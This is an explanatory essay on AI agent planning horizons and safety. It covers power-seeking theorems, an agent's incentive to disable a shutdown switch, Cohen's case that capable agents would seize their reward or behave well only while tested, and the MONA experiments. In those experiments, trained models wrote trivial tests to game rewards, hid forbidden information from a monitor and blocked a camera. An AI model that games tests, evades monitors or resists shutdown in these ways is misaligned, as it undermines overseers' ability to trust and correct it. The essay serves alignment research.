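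Accuracy fell quickly as the required chain grew longer. The model's first step was often a *myopic trap*, a step that looks best at the time but leads to a worse result. The model rarely recovered from an early mistake. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods they compared did equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of them failed.

The paper also proves that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Whenever the model scores one action above another, one can construct an environment where the higher-scoring action leads to a dead end and the other leads to an arbitrarily large reward. Keeping the five highest-scoring paths at each step instead of one doesn't remove the problem, because the environment can contain five high-scoring dead ends. In some of these environments, simulating the result of each action just one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

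The proof holds whatever the scores measure, even if they ignore the future entirely. If each action's score equals its true long-run value, the greedy choice is the best one, as with a perfectly shaped reward. So the more training teaches the model to count long-term consequences when it scores a next step, the less short-sighted its step-by-step reasoning is. Wang, Wu and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can teach this foresight, but object that the model still can't revise an early commitment while it acts.

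The FLARE method simulates possible futures, uses the results to choose the next action, and plans again after each step. Llama 3.1 8B using FLARE often did better than GPT-4o using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Both models are now old, so this comparison is better evidence of the value of looking ahead than of how well current models plan.

An agent can also act short-sightedly because it forgets. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected over 3,100 runs by agents based on GPT-5 and Claude models, on tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They lengthened the tasks in controlled ways and measured length by the fewest actions that could complete a task, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors became the main types of failure, such as acting in the wrong order or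 losing track of a constraint from the original request. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

An agent that forgets a constraint behaves just like one that gives it no weight. This matters for running a business, where we can predict behavior from the questionnaire results. With k = 0.0016, a model should spend $100 today on anything that will return more than $158 in a year. A person with k = 0.013 would want about $575. If the models acted on their stated preferences, they should invest far more readily than most people.

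Business simulations give little sign that impatience limits the models. In the original vending-machine test by Backlund and Petersson, the best models of early 2025 made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In those runs, the models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the model's working memory filled up.

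A later version of the test runs for a simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance. A high balance requires buying stock before selling it and keeping the business going for months, so it is better evidence of long-term competence than a questionnaire. But the score doesn't show which horizon the model is acting on. Unsold stock adds nothing to the final balance, so a model maximizing its score should stop reordering shortly before the end. A model that keeps its shelves full until the last day may be failing to track the date or running the shop as if it will stay open. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running the same model with and without an announced closing date, asking it near the end what day it is, and comparing how much stock it orders in the final weeks.

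## Is it safer to train agents on a short horizon?

An agent that runs a shop and gives no weight to next month won't buy an oven that takes two months to pay for itself. It also has no reason to spend this month making itself hard to replace. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose shortening agents' horizons, even if the agents then earn less.

One argument for a short horizon is that long-horizon agents with very different reward functions would all have a reason to gather money and spare capacity and to keep their options open. An agent that counts distant rewards values a state for what it can do from there, and these resources and options help with almost any aim.

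A shutdown removes every later reward, so preventing one also helps with almost any aim. Suppose an agent earns 1 coin a day, and each night there is a 1% chance that its owner switches it off for good. The most it would pay today to disable the switch is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-0.99\,\gamma}$$

| γ | Value with the switch disabled | Value with the switch working | Most the agent would pay |
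|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the agent would give up about two and a half years' earnings to disable the switch. A fully myopic agent would pay nothing to disable it, but would do so if someone offered it a single coin.

A long horizon also gives an agent a reason to influence later evaluations. If next week's audit affects its reward and its horizon extends that far, the agent can gain by deleting records the auditor will need. With a discount factor of γ = 0, it gains nothing by deleting them because only immediate reward counts.

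This matters only if the agent can find such plans and carry them out. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US policy group, Michael Cohen, who also worked on the Mentee agent, describes an agent he thinks is capable enough. It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It doesn't rule out in advance that interfering with its own reward signal would bring high reward, and it can test that idea without much loss. Cohen argues that such an agent will probably seize control of its reward if it can. It would then keep using resources to make an interruption less likely, because the chance of one never reaches zero.

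Cohen limits this claim to one category of agent and does not predict whether anyone will build one. The assumption about the reward signal is the easiest to doubt. He accepts that it is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse a machine that gave them pleasant experiences, and says nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. If TurnTrout is right that training needn't produce a system that aims at reward, the assumption may fail for some AI systems too.

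### Power and the discount factor

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the claim about options and shutdown. They define a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best possible discounted return for reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

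Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that has closed for good has only one future, so its power is 1/2. A shop that can stay as it is or switch permanently to another trade has power 2/3, the average of the better of two random draws. With ten trades to choose from, its power would be 10/11.

Turner and colleagues define what agents "tend" to do by shuffling which state gets which reward in a reward function. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the alternative is. They prove that this is true of any action that leads to a copy of everything the alternative offers, and possibly more. The result holds for every discount rate γ, so a short horizon doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open. But few environments are symmetrical enough to meet the theorem's conditions.

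Their results on shutdown apply to more environments, but only to agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Such agents tend to go where there are more states they could stay in for ever. Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue into a region with 99 such states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Shutting down gives the highest average reward in only 1% of cases. A fully myopic agent compares only the shutdown state with the next state on the way to the region, so it shuts down half the time.

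They prove less for γ close to 1. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether such actions also tend to be optimal for those values of γ. They conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

An agent can sometimes do better by taking a shorter route to less power. Suppose a long road leads to three places where an agent could settle, and a short road leads to two of them. The long road leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the short one is better whenever the best place is one of its two, which happens two thirds of the time. A short horizon doesn't eliminate power-seeking, though. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that optimal policies for short horizons may gather power that is useful soon, while those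 for a discount factor γ near 1 gather power that lasts. For example, an agent that helps run a shop might still seek the owner's bank password today, even if its horizon is only two days.

The main objection, which Turner and colleagues raise themselves, is that trained systems are not optimal policies. They add that agents can only partly observe most real tasks, and they caution that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Counting shuffled reward functions equally is also questionable, because designers don't pick rewards at random.

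*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) answers part of the objection. It replaces optimality with a weaker condition, that changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker from one outcome to another. Any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes meets this condition, even if it doesn't always choose the best one. The theorems can't settle whether training produces systems that choose in this way.

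### A ban on capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, and that the resources needed to build one should be strictly controlled. Cohen defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the ones it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning with a long horizon is the central example.

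The argument for a ban is that very capable agents are hard to test. A tester can't safely give one a real chance to escape human control, because it might succeed. A simulated chance works only if the agent doesn't recognise the test. An agent that recognises it, and has the goal of operating in the real world later, has a reason to behave well until then. Cohen therefore thinks years of successful tests on weaker agents would provide no evidence about the first agent able to recognise them.

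He accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless or even "magnificent", and would relax the ban once researchers can show which ones are safe. A shop agent with a ten-year plan would fit the definition, but the ban would apply only above some level of capability. Regulators would need to measure capability, and the usual proxy is the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that computing power is a poor guide to the risk from agents that plan over long periods, and that regulators should look instead at the sequences of actions these agents can take on their own.

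The word "designed" might also exclude from the definition systems that come to act on a longer horizon than their designers intended, as happened with population-based training. Language models are hard to classify. Cohen counts them as reinforcement learners if they have had any training on human feedback, but as weak ones, because most of their ability comes from imitating text.

Cohen has also proposed an agent that would be safe because of its short horizon. It works in a sealed room with one person and maximises only the reward within the current episode. When the person presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens. Even if the agent can predict how its advice will affect the outside world, nothing that happens there can change its reward. The design is inconvenient, since an agent in a sealed room can't answer customers or trade by the minute.

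### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train myopically without giving up on long-term results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent learns to choose actions that maximise the return. At step i, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must give it without observing what the action leads to.

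The math behind MONA is similar to that of potential-based shaping, where perfect estimates of future value let even a fully myopic agent act optimally. If the overseer's estimates equal the value of continuing as a human expert would, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA adds a reason to prefer the overseer's foresight to the agent's own, since the agent then learns only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

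MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the incentives for such hacking. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if its action can affect the variable and the variable affects what the agent is trained to maximise. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval for that action. A MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing now from making the overseer easier to mislead later.

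In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The code earned reward for the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The test score counted a tenth as much as the code score.

Suppose varied tests and trivial tests both get a perfect test score, and the model's code passes 80% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones.

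| | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA doesn't favour the varied ones, but removes the reason to avoid them.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking openly. When asked for a function that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held over ten training runs of each kind. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the team had told the model to act like a bad programmer at the start.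 They did this because it was already too good at these problems for training to make much difference.

In another experiment, on loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to pass forbidden information to its own later decision without alerting a monitor, but training with MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

*Camera Dropbox* is a small grid where an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. If the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.94 from the intended route and 1.80 from the hack. The hack would stop being worthwhile only if it took about 100 more steps than the intended route, but an episode lasts at most 50.

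The team computed the best behaviour for different planning horizons. They based approval on how valuable each state would be to an agent doing the task as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent did the task properly, but longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the team added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons stayed safe. Designers can't rely on this unless they know how many steps the shortest hack takes, which they usually don't.

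The researchers also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they had released, and then tried MONA with approval that was itself learned:

| Training | Hacked | Did the task as intended | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | about a million |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | about a million |
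| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows confirm what the original data contain, but they are not a new replication because Heath did not retrain those agents. In a separate test that helps explain the contrast, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack. MONA must therefore change what training rewards, not just keep the agent from discovering the hack.

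For the learned approval, Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The absence of hacking in the third row is weak evidence of safety because the agent mostly failed at the task, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. These were small pilot runs by one researcher, mostly without repeats, and longer training could have produced either competence or hacking. The approach also needs examples that someone has already recognised as hacks, whereas MONA is appealing because the overseer doesn't have to recognise them.

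### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer who checks predictions against results can undo the protection of a short horizon. In the loan experiment, the team replaced a language model's judgement of each summary with the result when a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The trained model learned to word its summaries so that the frozen copy reached the profitable decision, so the hack returned.

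Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options that trade safety against performance. At the safe end, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. A less restrictive overseer approves an action that should help if the agent continues, without watching it continue. The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might foresee that a hack will earn a high reward and bid it up without revealing that it is a hack. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

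This puts MONA at odds with the hindsight ratings that improved the shopping assistant. Those ratings prevented a deception within a single chat, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that for very capable systems, plans that span many steps are the greater danger. They would base approval on foresight and look for other ways to stop deception within a step.

### What the overseer doesn't understand

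MONA gives up good strategies along with bad ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues agree that a MONA agent would struggle to learn such a move, and that it will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary agent.

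How much that matters depends on how good the measure is. Go has a perfect measure, because the rules determine who won. In the test-writing experiment the measure was poor, and the agent that scored lower on it wrote better programs. A shop's revenue is in between, since an agent can raise it by serving customers well or by cheating them. An owner who can't follow the agent's strategy may not be able to tell which it is doing.

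She could instead let the agent plan freely and monitor it for bad behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this for current systems, which they think probably don't need MONA. But they worry about using the monitor's findings as a training signal, and compare a weak monitor to a weak antibiotic, which kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send malicious software by email, and a scanner catches it. If the agent loses reward each time, ordinary training may teach it to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for compressing the file unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

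### Hacks that fit in one step

Myopic training does not prevent a hack that needs only one step. In the test-writing task, the model could still have looked up the expected answers in the second step and written code that printed them. A flattering reply is another one-step hack. The researchers recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, since single steps are usually easier to check than long sequences.

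The safety of a short horizon depends largely on how much an agent can do in one step. If a shop agent's step is one order to a supplier, the owner can look at each order, but if its step is a complete business plan for the month, a whole scheme can fit inside it and a one-step horizon offers no protection. For systems much more capable than people, even a short step might do serious harm, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how short a step would need to be to prevent this.

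A horizon of several steps is a possible compromise, but its effects are hard to predict. Looking slightly further ahead can lower the total, as in the fork with rewards of 0, 50 and −50. An agent can also complete a long hack if the first part happens to be rewarded for other reasons. For example, if a box ends up in front of the camera by accident, even an agent with a short horizon may be able to exploit it. The researchers consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks, which seems right. But because these accidents are possible, there is no theorem that a horizon of M steps rules out hacks longer than M.

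### Myopic training and myopic thinking

Farquhar and colleagues also cite a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo, *Arguments against myopic training*, for the risk that a model learns to pursue its own aims while it works, whatever its training horizon. For instance, if developers give a model a stable character, that character might lead it to carry out hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and claim only that MONA removes an incentive. They can reply that hacking usually takes effort, and that effort tends to lower reward when it earns no approval. That should help against elaborate schemes, but much less against a hack that takes almost no effort.

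It is also unclear what counts as myopic thinking. A MONA agent has to anticipate distant consequences to guess what a far-sighted overseer will approve of, and the agent in Cohen's sealed room may know exactly what will happen after the door opens. A myopic system can therefore think about the future, and a better criterion would be whether it ever accepts less reward now to bring about something later that its training didn't reward. The theorem about control incentives can't show that a given system meets this criterion, because it describes the training objective and not the network that training produces. Researchers would have to examine the system's behaviour or its internal activity, and a system trying to look myopic could make its behaviour misleading.

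### Indifference to how long an episode lasts

Making an agent impatient is an indirect way to stop it from resisting shutdown. In the example with the switch, an agent with γ = 0.9 would still pay 0.8 coins to disable it, so it will resist whenever resisting costs less than that. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed the more direct approach of training agents to have no preference about how long they run.

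*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the condition *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). An agent that meets it prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. If a shop might close on day 30 or day 60, the agent prefers earning 900 coins by day 30 to 600 by day 30, but has no preference between 900 by day 30 and 2,000 by day 60. It can still be as patient as the owner likes when comparing runs of the same length, and would buy the oven in a 60-day run if the oven paid for itself by then.

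In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on Thornley's work and trained agents to behave this way with a reward called DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. As a simplified example, suppose an agent does its task perfectly ten times, and each run multiplies the reward for later runs of the same length by 0.9. The agent earns about 6.5 in total from ten long runs, but about 8.2 from five long runs and five short ones. The reward also has to depend on how close the agent comes to the best possible performance for that length, because longer runs offer more to collect and the agent would otherwise favor them.

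The team scored agents on *neutrality*, which is highest when every available length is equally likely, and on *usefulness*, which is how well the agent does given the length. In gridworlds, neural-network agents came close to the maximum on both. This is better than impatience could achieve, because the agents lost little performance within each length. But the environments were simple, and the result doesn't show that a language model trained this way would stay neutral in a situation unlike its training.

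The method also has a drawback for an owner who wants the shop to stay open. A perfectly neutral agent that can choose between a short run and a long one chooses the short one half the time, so she would need to prevent it from making that choice in normal business.

Neutrality addresses only one danger of a long horizon. It removes the preference for longer runs as a reason to resist shutdown, but an agent could have other reasons, and it could still gather resources or corrupt an evaluation within a run of fixed length. In Camera Dropbox, blocking the camera earns more reward than honest work in any run long enough to allow it, so an agent that compared only runs of the same length would still block it. MONA discourages that hack but doesn't make an agent indifferent to shutdown. The agent might still prevent shutdown if doing so brought immediate reward or the overseer's approval.
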